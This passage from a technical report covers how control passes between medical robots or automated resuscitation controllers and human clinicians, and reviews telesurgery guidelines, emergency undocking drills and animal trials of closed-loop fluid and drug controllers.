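| 13. What happens before line 10 runs out | Alarm at 40 minutes; paramedic calls the receiving hospital and prepares to pack the wound |
| 14. Signal to people nearby | Red lamp and a recorded voice: "Pressure is on. Do not move the arm." |
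| 15. How a person takes over | Paramedic packs the wound and presses by hand, then pulls the release lever |
| 16. Conditions for reconnecting | Stable link for ten seconds, fresh picture, matching controls, spoken confirmation from both ends |
| 17. Last test of each line | Date, vehicle, result and name of the person responsible |

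## Handing control from machine to human and back

In the example fallback plan, a paramedic takes over by packing the wound, pressing by hand and pulling the release lever. This works only if the paramedic knows what the robot was doing and has time to act. A handover transfers control, and the knowledge needed to use it, between a machine and a person or between two people. The knowledge takes longer to transfer than control, which can switch at the press of a pedal.

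### Planned and forced handovers

A planned handover happens at a time someone has chosen, usually while the patient is stable. A forced handover happens when the robot cannot continue because a part has failed or the patient has got worse.

| | Remote specialist takes over | Scene clinician takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Robot finds the spot for a chest needle; specialist steers the last part | Ambulance arrives at the hospital; paramedic presses by hand while the crew detaches the robot |
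| Forced | Robot cannot find the vessel it should clamp; the link still works | Link fails while the robot is pressing on a wound |

The clinician at the scene may not be able to do what the robot was doing, so a handover there usually means changing the treatment. A paramedic who takes over from a robot clamping a leg artery will pack the wound and press on it instead of placing another clamp. No such simpler treatment exists for a clamped artery deep in the abdomen, so the service should plan for that case as if the robot were alone, even when a paramedic is beside it.

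### What must pass with control

Whoever takes over needs to know five things:

- **What has been done**, with times and doses. A paramedic who doesn't know that the robot has injected a painkiller may give another.
- **What the tool is touching, and how hard.** An arm that looks idle may be all that is keeping an artery closed.
- **What is still bleeding or running.** An infusion pump can keep going after the arm has stopped.
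- **What failed.** If only the video is lost, the force reading is still usable.
- **How long the present state is safe.** This should be a clock time, because "20 minutes" is out of date as soon as someone has said it.

The robot should display all five items at the scene throughout the treatment, because in a forced handover nobody has time to collect them and the specialist may have no way to speak to the people there.

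### Why people who only watch take over badly

Psychologists call a person's grasp of a changing situation "situation awareness". Mica Endsley, who developed the concept, divided it into perceiving the facts, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. When a robot is pressing on a wound, for example, its supervisor might notice that the force has dropped, realize that the pad has slipped and expect shock within minutes. A person steering the robot picks up much of this while working, but one who is only watching has to keep looking for it, and attention drifts when nothing happens for half an hour.

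Handing control from the robot to its human supervisor gets harder as the supervisor comes to trust the robot. After the robot has been right 200 times, checking it feels like wasted effort, and the supervisor starts to confirm its proposals without reading them.

Specialists who supervise the robot also lose practice. If a specialist supervises 100 patients' care a year and the robot needs help with one in 50, the specialist takes over twice a year, both times in a case too hard for the robot.

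Anaesthetists have studied situation awareness for longer than robot surgeons have, since much of their work is watching monitors. In *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues (2016) had two experts review 200 incident reports from German hospitals. They found awareness errors in 81.5% of the reports, with failures to perceive something in 38%, to understand it in 31.5% and to anticipate what would happen next in 12%. *User Perceptions of Different Vital Signs Monitor Modalities During High-Fidelity Simulation* attributes two-thirds of the anaesthetic complications that end in death or permanent brain damage to poor awareness.

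These figures show that awareness often fails when things go wrong, but they don't show that automation caused the failures. People chose which incidents to report, and reviewers who know that a case ended badly can easily spot what somebody missed. *Comparison of the Effects of Automated and Manual Record Keeping* describes older experiments in which anaesthetists stayed just as vigilant when a machine or an assistant kept the records for them. Taking away paperwork therefore seems harmless, but record keeping is a much smaller part of the job than controlling the treatment.

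There is little direct evidence on handover in surgical robotics. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* notes that researchers rarely assess it. According to the paper, a robot should recognize trouble and request help as early as possible, and give up control safely and with minimal delay when the surgeon wants to take over.

*Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (2024) describes an experiment in which the robot's share of the work depended on the surgeon's attention. The robot drilled into bone at a set speed while the surgeon concentrated on the task. When the surgeon was distracted, the robot gradually stopped adding force, so drilling continued only if the surgeon pushed, but it kept enforcing its safety limits. This was safer and less tiring than leaving the work entirely to the robot or the person,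 but only three people took part. The approach could suit a needle that has not yet entered the chest, because stopping there does no harm. It would be dangerous for a pad on an artery, where the robot must maintain pressure whether or not anyone is watching. An attentive specialist may also misunderstand the situation, for example if the picture has frozen.

### What automated driving adds

Researchers have run far more handover experiments with cars, but many of the reported times are how long the experimenters gave drivers to take over, not how long drivers needed. Drivers had eight seconds to regain control in *Highly automated driving* and about seven seconds' warning in *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance*. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* used five seconds, citing earlier findings that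 this is enough for a driver to start responding.

Drivers can take back control of an automated car before they are able to steer it steadily. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers under no time pressure took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after taking over for their steering to stabilize.

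The short warning times used for drivers hardly apply to a medical robot. A driver is already in the seat, facing the road and about to do something familiar, but a paramedic may be at the patient's head with both hands on an airway, and a lost link gives no warning. Seven seconds is therefore close to a best case. The slow recovery of steering probably transfers better, because a specialist who has just taken over also has to relearn how the tool responds. It would be sensible to allow no invasive step in the first 40 seconds after a takeover unless the patient cannot wait.

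Some failures trigger no alarm. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, participants supervised a simulated car with their hands resting loosely on the wheel and had to decide for themselves when to take over. A robot whose position estimate has drifted also fails without an alarm, and the person watching it can't feel a wheel move in a way that might reveal the problem.

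### Is there enough time?

A forced handover is safe only if it ends before the patient's time in the fallback state runs out:

time to notice + time to reach the patient + time to understand + time to act < tolerance time.

Suppose a paramedic needs 5 seconds to notice the alarm, 20 to reach the robot, 30 to understand the situation and 60 to pack the wound and press, for a total of 115 seconds. The table applies these illustrative figures to the clamp and the bleeding wound from the earlier tolerance-time examples.

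| | Clamp still holding a limb artery | Pressure released from a wound |
|---|---|---|
| Handover time | 115 s | 115 s |
| Patient's condition | Clamp on for 50 minutes, limit 2 hours | Can lose another 1,000 mL, bleeding at 500 mL a minute |
| Tolerance time | 70 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Time to spare | 68 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Blood lost during the handover | Little or none | About 960 mL |

The main danger with the clamp is rushing. The paramedic has more than an hour, and the worst mistake is opening the clamp before something else controls the bleeding.

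The released pressure meets the condition by only five seconds, which is too small a margin to rely on. If the wound bleeds at 550 mL a minute instead of 500, the tolerance time drops to 109 seconds and the handover comes too late. A service should therefore add up slow times rather than average ones.

If a loudspeaker on the robot plays "Pressure lost, right groin, press now", the paramedic can press first and find out the rest afterwards. If the paramedic takes 5 seconds to notice, 20 to reach the patient, 5 to take in the message and 5 to get a hand on the wound, the patient loses about 290 mL of blood in the 35 seconds before pressure is applied. Seating the paramedic within arm's reach of the patient could also save most of the 20 seconds.

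### What the rules for telesurgery require

Two professional guidelines from 2026 deal with handover in hospitals. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026) reports the international consensus of the Clinical Robotic Surgery Association (CRSA), published in July. Experts drafted and voted on 21 recommendations, which a jury of ten people without expertise in remote surgery then reviewed. *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Japan Surgical Society's position. Its main rules cover "telesurgical support", in which a remote surgeon and a local one share an operation.

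| | CRSA consensus | Japan Surgical Society |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be with the patient? | Nurses, anaesthesia staff and an accredited surgeon who can do the operation or control bleeding; this surgeon is in the room for the critical parts of high-risk operations and otherwise on site | A surgeon who has done the procedure before or had direct instruction in it, with a team able to finish without remote help |
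| Who may order a stop? | A person named in advance for each type of emergency | The local surgeon or local staff, following written criteria |
| How do the teams settle roles? | Whole team agrees before the day of surgery and tells the patient | Joint conference, recorded in the patient's notes |
| Who is responsible for the outcome? | All members of the team share liability | Local surgeon and head of the local hospital, unless a written agreement shares it |

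The CRSA rule on liability is the weakest entry in the table. Only 76% of the experts voted for it, below the conference's 80% threshold, though the jury approved it unanimously. Fong and colleagues rate the evidence for agreeing roles in advance as very low and the evidence for the local surgeon as low, so these are mostly careful opinions. Several of the experts work for, or hold shares in, companies that sell robots or remote surgery services. The demand for a surgeon on site is more convincing as a result, because it makes those companies' products harder to sell.

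Neither guideline would allow a robot to operate at a roadside without a surgeon. The CRSA classes an operation as high-risk if the chance of major bleeding that needs a transfusion is above 1.5%, and many of the casualties such a robot would treat are already bleeding heavily. The Japanese guideline has a category for operations with no surgeon beside the patient, "full telesurgery", in which the other local staff would have to respond to an emergency. Japan does not currently permit full telesurgery, and Mori and colleagues say it would need extremely high reliability.

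Both documents can be this strict because they assume a patient who could travel or wait. For a casualty with no other hope of treatment, a service would have to argue for an exception and should not claim to be following the guidelines.

Several of the Japanese rules would work in an ambulance without changes. The console must be able to switch control between the two surgeons and must record every switch. The voice and video connection between the teams must use a separate line from the robot's, so that the specialist can still communicate if the robot's link fails. The teams also need an emergency channel, such as a mobile phone, and must check it beforehand.

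### London to Gibraltar

On 4 March 2026, the surgeon Prokar Dasgupta used a robot controlled from a console in London to remove the prostate of a patient 2,400 km away in Gibraltar. The London Clinic (2026) gives the delay as 48 ms, and King's College London (2026) as 60 ms. The fibre link had a 5G backup, according to IET's *Robot assisted prostate surgery carried out remotely between London and Gibraltar*. Fox News reports that two urological surgeons on the local team, James Allen and Paul Hughes, were ready to step in.

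If both links had failed, surgeons who knew the patient and the plan would have taken over from a few steps away. They would have had an anaesthetized patient, a lit theatre and instruments within reach. They would have spent almost none of the 115 seconds reaching the patient, and few of them working out what was happening. At a crash site, by contrast, the local team may be one paramedic who has never seen inside an abdomen.

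The operation went well, so it tested the link but not the handover. Libnanews points out that the public announcements do not describe the fallback plan.

### Getting the robot out of the way

The robot may have to be detached from the patient, or "undocked", before anyone can treat the patient by hand. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, Hübler, Hensel and colleagues (2026) cite their own earlier measurements of undocking times in routine operations, which were 4.0 minutes for a da Vinci robot and 5.6 minutes for a Hugo robot.

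Researchers simulated a cardiac arrest in working operating theatres in Dresden to see how fast the handover could be in an emergency. Six teams of six people, all with at least a year's experience of their robot, went through the simulation three times. After the first round, they received a five-step checklist: announce the emergency, turn on the lights, call for help, undock the robot and reposition the table. The last round was unannounced and took place three to five months later, with the teams reshuffled.

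| Mean time | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the arrest to the start of undocking | 18.5 s | 12.8 s | 7.2 s |
| Undocking itself | 29.7 s | 30.0 s | 33.0 s |
| From the arrest to the first chest compression | 58.2 s | 46.8 s | 31.8 s |

The teams saved time by starting to remove the robot sooner and by wasting less time between undocking and the first compression. The removal itself did not get faster. In the first round, only a third of the teams announced the emergency properly and only a third turned on the lights. In the last round, five of the six announced it properly and all six turned on the lights. Training should therefore focus on deciding and announcing at least as much as on removing the robot.

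The da Vinci took 21 seconds on average to remove and the Hugo took 41, but chest compressions began about equally soon with both. In five of the nine Hugo runs, someone started compressions once the instruments were out but before all the arms were clear. Hübler and colleagues advise against writing this into a protocol, because it is easier to verify that the whole robot is off than that no instrument remains inside. A paramedic working alone may not be able to follow that advice, so a robot for ambulances should show clearly, perhaps with a lamp on each arm, when each tool is out of the body.

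Other simulations found similar gains. Hübler and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which training cut the time to compressions from 101 to 48 seconds and from 71 to 25 seconds. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes a series of 20 practice conversions to open surgery in which the time fell by 55.2% and the most common kind of error was doing steps in the wrong order.

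All of these teams worked in hospitals on manikins or models, and most had several people to share the work. One untrained team in Dresden took 106 seconds to start compressions, while trained teams averaged 32 seconds. The 106-second figure is better for planning ambulance care, though an ambulance crew may take even longer.

Small mechanical details can also obstruct a handover. According to *Standardising robotic system setup*, a surgical robot's cart cannot drive away while any arm is still attached to its tube, even if the tube is already out of the patient. After a power failure, someone has to find the manual drive lever. Opening a jammed instrument takes a hexagonal key, which should be tied to the robot's arm in an ambulance.

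### Who is in command?

Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, asked 52 robotic theatre staff and other experts from ten countries what a team should do when it has to undock a robot in an emergency, and the panel agreed on 37 statements. The surgeon should declare the emergency aloud and name any arm that is controlling bleeding, and the team should repeat which arm must stay. Every panellist who voted on the point agreed that this arm must stay in place until something else controls the bleeding.

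Nearly all the panel (97.6%) agreed that the bedside team should not start removing instruments without an explicit instruction from the surgeon at the console. This rule would be dangerous in telesurgery, although it makes sense when the console is in the same room. If the surgeon is 500 km away and the link is down, the team would be waiting for an instruction that cannot arrive. The Japanese rule, under which local staff decide when to stop, is safer for a remote robot.

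Confusion can also arise while everything works. If the specialist and the paramedic each believe the other is in control, nobody acts on a falling blood pressure. If both believe they are in control, one may move the arm while the other has a hand under it. Four rules would prevent most of this:

1. Only one person at a time may order the robot to move, and a lamp on the robot shows who that is.
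2. Anyone may order a stop. "Stop" puts the robot into its fallback state and never means "let go".
3. Control passes only when the receiver has said "I have control".
4. If the link is lost, command passes to the scene clinician at once, without discussion.

*Standardising robotic system setup* reports no expert consensus that every briefing should assign undocking roles, possibly because emergencies are so rare. In an ambulance with a crew of two, assigning these roles takes five seconds and is worth doing every time.

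### Giving control back to the machine

When a paramedic returns control to the robot, the robot's information may be out of date. While the paramedic was working, the patient may have moved, gauze may have covered the wound, or somebody may have given a drug by hand. The robot should scan the area again, check the part that failed and request new approval instead of resuming the old plan.

When a robot takes over pressing on a bleeding wound, the paramedic should keep pressing while the robot positions its pad and builds up force, then ease off gradually and watch for blood. An infusion controller should start at the rate the paramedic was using and needs a record of every dose given by hand. Otherwise, its first action may be an abrupt change in dose. Designers have paid little attention to such handovers, even in hospitals. *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping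 detection* notes that work on automated anaesthesia has largely overlooked the need for doctors to switch modes by hand.

The change of control also has to be obvious to everyone present. In the experiment with seven seconds' warning, the car played the words "Entering autonomous mode" when it resumed control. A robot arm above a patient should play a similar announcement before it moves.

### One specialist watching several robots

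A specialist who approves plans for several robots in turn gets into trouble when two of them need help at once. If each of *n* robots needs the specialist's full attention for a fraction *p* of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a robot needing help finds the specialist already wanted elsewhere is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

If *p* is 10%, the probability is 10% for two robots, 27% for four and 41% for six. The real probabilities could be higher, because a network outage or software fault can affect all the robots at once.

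Switching between patients takes time too. Suppose two pads slip at the same moment and the specialist, already at the console, needs 5 seconds to notice, 30 to understand each case and 60 to act on it. The first patient gets help after 95 seconds and the second after 185. If both patients have a tolerance time of two minutes, the second is likely to be harmed.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews experiments on people working with automation. In some, one person directed several uncrewed vehicles by choosing between proposed plans, which resembles approving needle sites for several patients. The review has little evidence on rescuing one patient when a plan fails, and the demands of that rescue should determine how many robots a specialist supervises. Until someone tests this with medical robots, a specialist should supervise no more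 than one robot at a time in a step where failure would leave only minutes to respond. The specialist's other robots should be scanning or holding a state that can be sustained.

### A handover script and a drill

In this example, a paramedic called Sam takes over as planned from a robot that is pressing a pad on a groin artery. The remote specialist speaks the handover message, which takes about 20 seconds.

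| What must pass | Words |
|---|---|
| Who takes over | "Sam, prepare to take control." |
| What has been done | "Pad on the right groin since 14:20." |
| What the tool is touching | "It is pressing at 60 newtons. Leave the arm where it is." |
| What is bleeding or running | "No bleeding seen. Saline running, left arm." |
| What failed | "Video is failing. Force reading is good." |
| How long this is safe | "Safe until 15:20." |
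| What to do next | "Pack and press by hand, then pull the lever." |

Sam repeats the three items that could kill the patient if misheard (the arm stays, safe until 15:20, press before pulling the lever), then says "I have control". If the link is already lost, a loudspeaker on the robot plays the same items, based on the robot's own readings. If the pressure has come off, the place to press and "press now" come first, and everything else waits.

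The drill takes its three sessions from *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery*, in which Ballas, Cesta and colleagues (2019) ran a practice session, a review and a final test within a month. The drill's unannounced repeat comes from Dresden.

1. Use the real vehicle, a manikin that bleeds and the normal crew, at night for at least half the runs.
2. Draw the failure at random. It could be a lost link while the pad holds, a pad that slips, a needle stopped halfway, or a video picture that freezes without an alarm.
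3. In some runs, stop everything without warning, cover the screens and ask what the tool is touching, what that means for the patient and what will happen in the next two minutes. *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* used this kind of interruption with 15 drivers who took over a simulated car from a surgical robot's console.
4. Film each run, and time noticing, reaching, understanding and acting separately. Count how many items of the script got across.
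5. Finish by handing control back to the robot, with the overlap.
6. Repeat the drill unannounced after three to five months, with different people working together.

The crew passes if its slowest run is shorter than the tolerance time for that failure. Even after 20 passes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, so the service should keep counting passes and failures. If the crew fails, the film shows which of the four times was too long. More practice may shorten the time to understand, but if the paramedic cannot reach the wound in time, the seat has to move.

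## Supervising a treatment that runs by itself

Once a paramedic has handed an infusion back to its controller, little manual work remains. Closed-loop treatment can run for hours, with the controller measuring the patient and adjusting the dose without anyone's approval. The best case to study is automatic resuscitation, which replaces lost blood and supports blood pressure until a surgeon can stop the bleeding. Researchers have tested it in a moving ambulance and in helicopters, but only on pigs.

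The system they used was ReFit, which the University of Pittsburgh developed in a military project called Trauma Care in a Rucksack (TRACIR).

### How ReFit chooses a dose

*Autonomous precision resuscitation during ground and air transport* (Pinsky, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes ReFit, a system that controls four pumps. The pumps deliver whole blood, calcium, lactated Ringer's (a salt solution) and norepinephrine (a drug that narrows the blood vessels). ReFit's measurements come from a catheter in an artery.

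A bleeding patient's pressure can be low because there is too little fluid in the vessels or because the vessels have relaxed. More fluid helps only with the lack of fluid, so ReFit estimates how much fluid would help from the pulse pressure, which is the difference between the highest and lowest pressure in a heartbeat. Each breath from a ventilator briefly reduces the flow of blood back to the heart. A well-filled heart pumps almost as much as before, but an underfilled one pumps noticeably less, and the pulse pressure swings with the breathing. Over 20 seconds,

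pulse pressure variation = (largest pulse pressure − smallest) ÷ average pulse pressure.

The treatment then follows fixed rules:

1. ReFit treats when the mean arterial pressure is below 60 mmHg or the heart rate is above 110 beats a minute, and stops when neither is true. The operator can set a different target pressure.
2. It begins with 250 mL of whole blood over five minutes, then 1 g of calcium chloride over another five. If the pressure or heart rate is still outside its limit, it gives a second 250 mL of blood.
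3. After that it works in 15-minute cycles, with five minutes to give a dose, five to let it take effect and five to measure the result.
4. The pulse pressure variation sets the dose of lactated Ringer's, as the table shows.
5. If the pressure is still below 60 mmHg after the first dose of that fluid, norepinephrine starts at 0.03 micrograms per kilogram per minute (µg/kg/min). It changes in steps of 0.01, up to a maximum of 0.3.
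6. ReFit reduces norepinephrine when the pressure has stayed above 60 mmHg for a whole cycle without more fluid and the vessels seem firm enough to hold it. The test for firmness is the pulse pressure variation divided by the variation in the volume of blood per heartbeat, which has to be above 1.

| Pulse pressure variation | Fluid dose | For a 70 kg person |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | None | None |
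| 10% to below 30% | 5 mL/kg | 350 mL |
| 30% to below 50% | 8 mL/kg | 560 mL |
| 50% or more | 10 mL/kg | 700 mL |

Pinsky and colleagues say they chose these bands arbitrarily, between the smallest dose doctors usually try and the largest they consider safe to give in five minutes.

An imaginary 70 kg patient has already had the blood and calcium, and has a pressure of 52 mmHg and a heart rate of 118. The pulse pressure ranges from 28 to 40 mmHg with an average of 34, so the variation is 12/34, or 35%. ReFit gives 560 mL over five minutes, waits five minutes, then measures for another five. The pressure is now 57 mmHg, which is still too low, but the pulse pressure ranges only from 37 to 40 mmHg, a variation of about 8%. In the next cycle, ReFit therefore starts norepinephrine instead of giving more fluid. The dose is 0.03 µg/kg/min, or 2.1 µg/min for this patient. If the pressure then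 stays at 64 mmHg for a full cycle and the firmness test gives 1.1, ReFit lowers the dose to 0.02 µg/kg/min.

The waiting time keeps ReFit from overshooting by correcting a dose before it has finished working, but it also makes ReFit slow to react. If a clot gives way just as a dose begins and the patient bleeds at 100 mL a minute, the patient will lose 1.5 litres before the next dose. Ahmed's *Expert Care, No Expert Needed* describes a similar system at Johns Hopkins University that uses three-minute cycles and has a separate alarm mode for sudden deterioration.

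### Twelve treated pigs, four of them on the move

Pinsky and colleagues anaesthetised 15 pigs of about 31 kg, put them on ventilators and cut through the liver of each in two places. Once the mean pressure had stayed below 40 mmHg for most of five minutes, they packed the livers of 12 pigs with surgical pads and closed the abdomen. ReFit started half an hour later. All 12 were alive three hours after the injury. The other three pigs received no treatment. Two died, after 45 and 60 minutes, and the third was still in shock at three hours, with a pressure of 45 mmHg.

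The untreated pigs had no packing either, so the experiment compares packing plus ReFit with no treatment, and some of the difference in survival must be due to the packing. Measuring what the controller added would require a group with packed livers that received either ordinary fluids or no fluids. Packing a liver also requires a surgeon, so a patient at a roadside would bleed faster than the treated pigs did.

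Eight of the treated pigs stayed in the laboratory and took 49 minutes on average to reach their first cycle without a change of treatment. The four that travelled took 42 minutes on average. Two flew by helicopter for 24 and 36 minutes. The other two rode in an ambulance for 30 minutes to an airport, then flew back in 12 and 35 minutes. All four set off after receiving the first blood and calcium, and ReFit kept running from the operating table until they returned to the laboratory. Nobody had to correct the treatment.

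The transported pigs were less stable than you would expect from the survival figures. All four had a brief drop in blood pressure when the team lifted them from the table to the stretcher. After first stabilising, they needed an average of 13.8 mL/kg of fluid, compared with 2.5 mL/kg in the laboratory group. Two hours after stabilising, their mean blood pressure was 60.6 mmHg with a standard deviation of 5.4, so at least one of the four must have been below the 60 mmHg threshold. Four animals are too few to tell whether the journey caused this instability.

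The samples are small. Even with 12 survivors out of 12, the true death rate could be as high as 22%, and for the four that travelled, it could be as high as 53%.

Several other conditions would be hard to reproduce before hospital. Someone had already placed the arterial catheter, which is difficult in a patient whose arteries have nearly collapsed. Each pig received its own blood, drawn beforehand. The pigs were on ventilators, and pulse pressure variation becomes unreliable in patients who breathe for themselves, as many casualties do. ReFit treats only lack of fluid and relaxed blood vessels, not a tension pneumothorax or an injured heart.

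### The cable that came loose

While people were moving the third transported pig out of the ambulance, the cable from the blood pressure monitor to ReFit's computer lost its connection. The controller froze, and because it had no alarm for a lost signal, 10 minutes passed before anyone noticed. After the team repaired the connection, the system took another 15 minutes to restart, including the time it needed to observe the pig again. Throughout, norepinephrine continued to flow at its last rate, which pushed the pig's blood pressure above the target. When the readings returned, ReFit reduced the dose.

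The break was between the monitor and the computer, so the monitor was probably still showing a normal trace. Anyone who glanced at it would have had no reason to suspect that the pump was no longer responding to its readings.

Constant infusion was a better default than stopping the pump. In the earlier example of a patient who depends on such a drug, blood pressure becomes dangerous about 3.3 minutes after the pump stops, and this fault went unnoticed for much longer than that. The pig instead received too much drug, which did it little apparent harm, although high blood pressure can dislodge a clot in a torn liver.

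But a constant rate is right only while the patient's condition stays the same, and ReFit gives no new fluid in its fallback state. If the pig had started bleeding again at 100 mL a minute, it could have lost its whole blood volume within the 25 minutes. The serious mistake was letting the fallback state run without telling anyone.

Pinsky and colleagues have since added a disconnection alarm and more secure connectors, and kept the constant rate as the default. Their university's newer system, CRUISE, uses monitors that need no arterial catheter. When it detects no signal, a backup program instead gives fluid and vasopressors (drugs that narrow the vessels, such as norepinephrine) until the signal returns. *A Closed Loop Resuscitation System Driven by Non-invasive Parameters Restores Perfusion* (Poropatich, 2026) reports that in pigs with the same kind of liver injury, the backup started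 in every animal, on average 8.6 minutes after the cut. The team resuscitated all the pigs, and the pressure signal was present for 94% of the treatment time.

The two defaults suit different faults. A skin sensor often loses its signal because blood pressure has fallen so far that hardly any blood reaches the skin beneath it, and giving more treatment is then a sensible guess. A signal lost to a loose cable is not evidence about the patient's condition. If CRUISE's sensor slipped off someone with normal blood pressure, the backup could raise that pressure to a harmful level.

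A controller should try to identify why the signal was lost before it changes the dose. If the monitor reports a good signal but the computer receives nothing, the fault is in the cable, and the rate should stay constant. If the sensor is in place and a separate pulse oximeter has also lost the pulse, the patient is probably in deep shock. In both cases the alarm should sound within seconds. A constant rate should have a time limit, perhaps the five minutes that ReFit normally allows for measuring, after which a person has to choose the dose.

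### A faster controller with no rule for stopping

The US Army Institute of Surgical Research has built a controller that learns how each patient responds. *Adaptive* in its name, adaptive resuscitation controller (ARC), refers to this. It infuses a known volume, measures the rise in pressure and sets the flow to raise the pressure at a chosen pace:

flow = desired rise per minute ÷ rise per mL.

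The version in *In Vivo Evaluation of Two Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers* gives 100 mL in the first minute and aims to raise the pressure by 6 mmHg a minute. If those 100 mL raise it by 4 mmHg, each mL adds 0.04 mmHg, so the flow should be 150 mL a minute to meet the target.

Snider, Vega and colleagues (2024), in *In vivo evaluation of an adaptive resuscitation controller*, tested ARC on 15 pigs of about 40 kg. Three died while the team was drawing blood, before the controller had started. In the remaining 12, ARC reached the target of 65 mmHg in 2.0 minutes on average with whole blood and held it for two hours with salt solution. It overshot the target by 14%, to about 74 mmHg. ARC's time is not directly comparable with ReFit's much longer one. The researchers had stopped the bleeding before ARC began treatment, whereas ReFit's pigs had torn livers, and ReFit's time runs until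 a whole cycle passes without a change.

The team then bled the pigs again and gave them only salt solution. ARC took 4.3 minutes to reach the target and used an average of 52 mL a minute, which comes to about 6 litres over two hours. Each pig held less than 3 litres of blood. The concentration of red cells fell to 69% of its previous level.

Part of the problem comes from the formula, because when a patient stops responding to fluid, pressure rises less per mL and the calculated flow grows. At 0.01 mmHg per mL, the calculated flow in the example above would be 600 mL a minute. Snider and colleagues acknowledge that ARC keeps infusing in this situation, which can fill the lungs with fluid and strain the heart. One pig's heart failed during a high flow of salt solution, and the team lowered the target pressure for two others because the pressure in their large veins was rising. ReFit's rule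 of giving no fluid when the variation is below 10% is slower and cruder, but it protects against infusing a patient who has stopped responding.

The Army group is now adding a drug, norepinephrine. *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration* (Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues, 2026) compares ten ways of controlling its dose on a bench setup that imitates a pig's circulation with pumps and a valve. Some overshot the target, others never reached it, and three did well enough for further tests.

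### Controllers against a physician

In *Performance of closed-loop resuscitation of haemorrhagic shock*, Libert, Chenegros and colleagues (2018) compared how well these controllers and a doctor treated rats. The aim was to keep the systolic pressure, the peak of each beat, between 80 and 90 mmHg for an hour.

| | Time in the target range | Time to reach it | Changes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician, fluid | 77% | 226 s | 30 |
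| Better fluid controller | 81% | 252 s | 1,159 |
| Physician, fluid and norepinephrine | 60% | 434 s | 20 |
| Controller, fluid and norepinephrine | 74% | 160 s | 55 |

These are medians for groups of ten. Only the last controller's faster rise and the numbers of changes differed significantly. The faster rise is less impressive because the physician had to follow a protocol that alternated fluid with norepinephrine and raised the drug's dose only every three minutes. A doctor free to judge the dose might have been quicker.

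Three more rats in the physician's fluid group died early, and Libert and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. None of the 20 rats on fluid controllers died. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 20, so deaths are worth counting in a larger study.

The physician in this experiment had no other tasks and had to intervene every two minutes. A paramedic who also has an airway to manage could not keep up that pace. This is a stronger reason to automate resuscitation before hospital than any advantage over an undistracted doctor. Pinsky and colleagues likewise found ReFit only about as fast as a senior critical care physician.

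Libert and colleagues also learned that fluid and norepinephrine need a common controller. When they ran separate controllers, both reacted to the same low blood pressure, and the pressure swung widely. Linking the permitted norepinephrine dose to the volume of fluid stopped the swings.

### Trials in people

Closed-loop control of blood pressure is not new in hospitals. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems for patients in surgery and intensive care. Closed-loop treatment of bleeding has had much less study in people. In *Closed-loop- and decision-assist-guided fluid therapy of human hemorrhage* (2017), researchers drew blood from volunteers and then treated them with fluids. Both an automatic controller and a system that only gave advice reached the treatment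 goal more efficiently than boluses calculated from a formula. However, the volunteers lost a measured amount of blood, which made them much easier to treat than a patient with a torn liver.

No published trial appears to have let a controller treat a bleeding patient before hospital. The closest is a planned study of CRUISE in 60 adults in shock on helicopters around Pittsburgh. In June, a copy of the registry entry (Syfrah, 2026) listed the study as not yet recruiting, with main results due in May 2027. CRUISE will record what it would have advised, and the researchers will compare this with what the crew did.

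This is a sensible and safe way to begin, but comparing the total time to resuscitate is an odd main measure because the system gives no treatment. It would be more useful to assess whether the advice was reasonable and how often the signal failed in flight, which the recordings can show.

The study excludes people with an irregular heartbeat, because their pulse pressure varies for reasons unrelated to fluid. Pitt School of Medicine calls CRUISE semi-autonomous and says it supports human decisions, so its first use in patients may well be to give advice.

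### What the supervisor has to watch

Whether a person can approve every dose depends on how often the controller makes decisions. ReFit makes about four an hour, which a remote specialist could easily confirm. The better fluid controller in the rat study made an adjustment every three seconds.

The alternative is for the supervisor to let the controller work within set limits and step in only when something looks wrong. Johnson (2026), who co-founded a company in the field, calls this managing "by exception" in *Precision Automated Critical Care Management (PACC-MAN)*. PACC-MAN is another resuscitation system. Its early display was a stream of numbers that only an engineer could read. The new one shows coloured zones, the reason for each action, the last 30 minutes of readings and a timed log, and the supervisor can override the controller with one tap.

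That is a good display, but a supervisor managing by exception would probably have missed the loose cable, because nothing looked wrong for 10 minutes. Supervisors also need scheduled checks, once per cycle and after every time the patient is moved. Both the cable failure and the falls in pressure happened while people were moving the pigs.

The supervisor should first check whether the signal is believable. A missing trace is easier to spot than a wrong reading. A pressure sensor that has slipped 10 cm below the heart reads about 7 mmHg too high, so a true pressure of 55 mmHg appears as 62 and ReFit withholds treatment. The pressure can also be right while the pulse pressure variation is wrong, if the patient has begun to breathe without the ventilator or the heartbeat has become irregular. The controller then starts treatment on time but gives the wrong amount of fluid.

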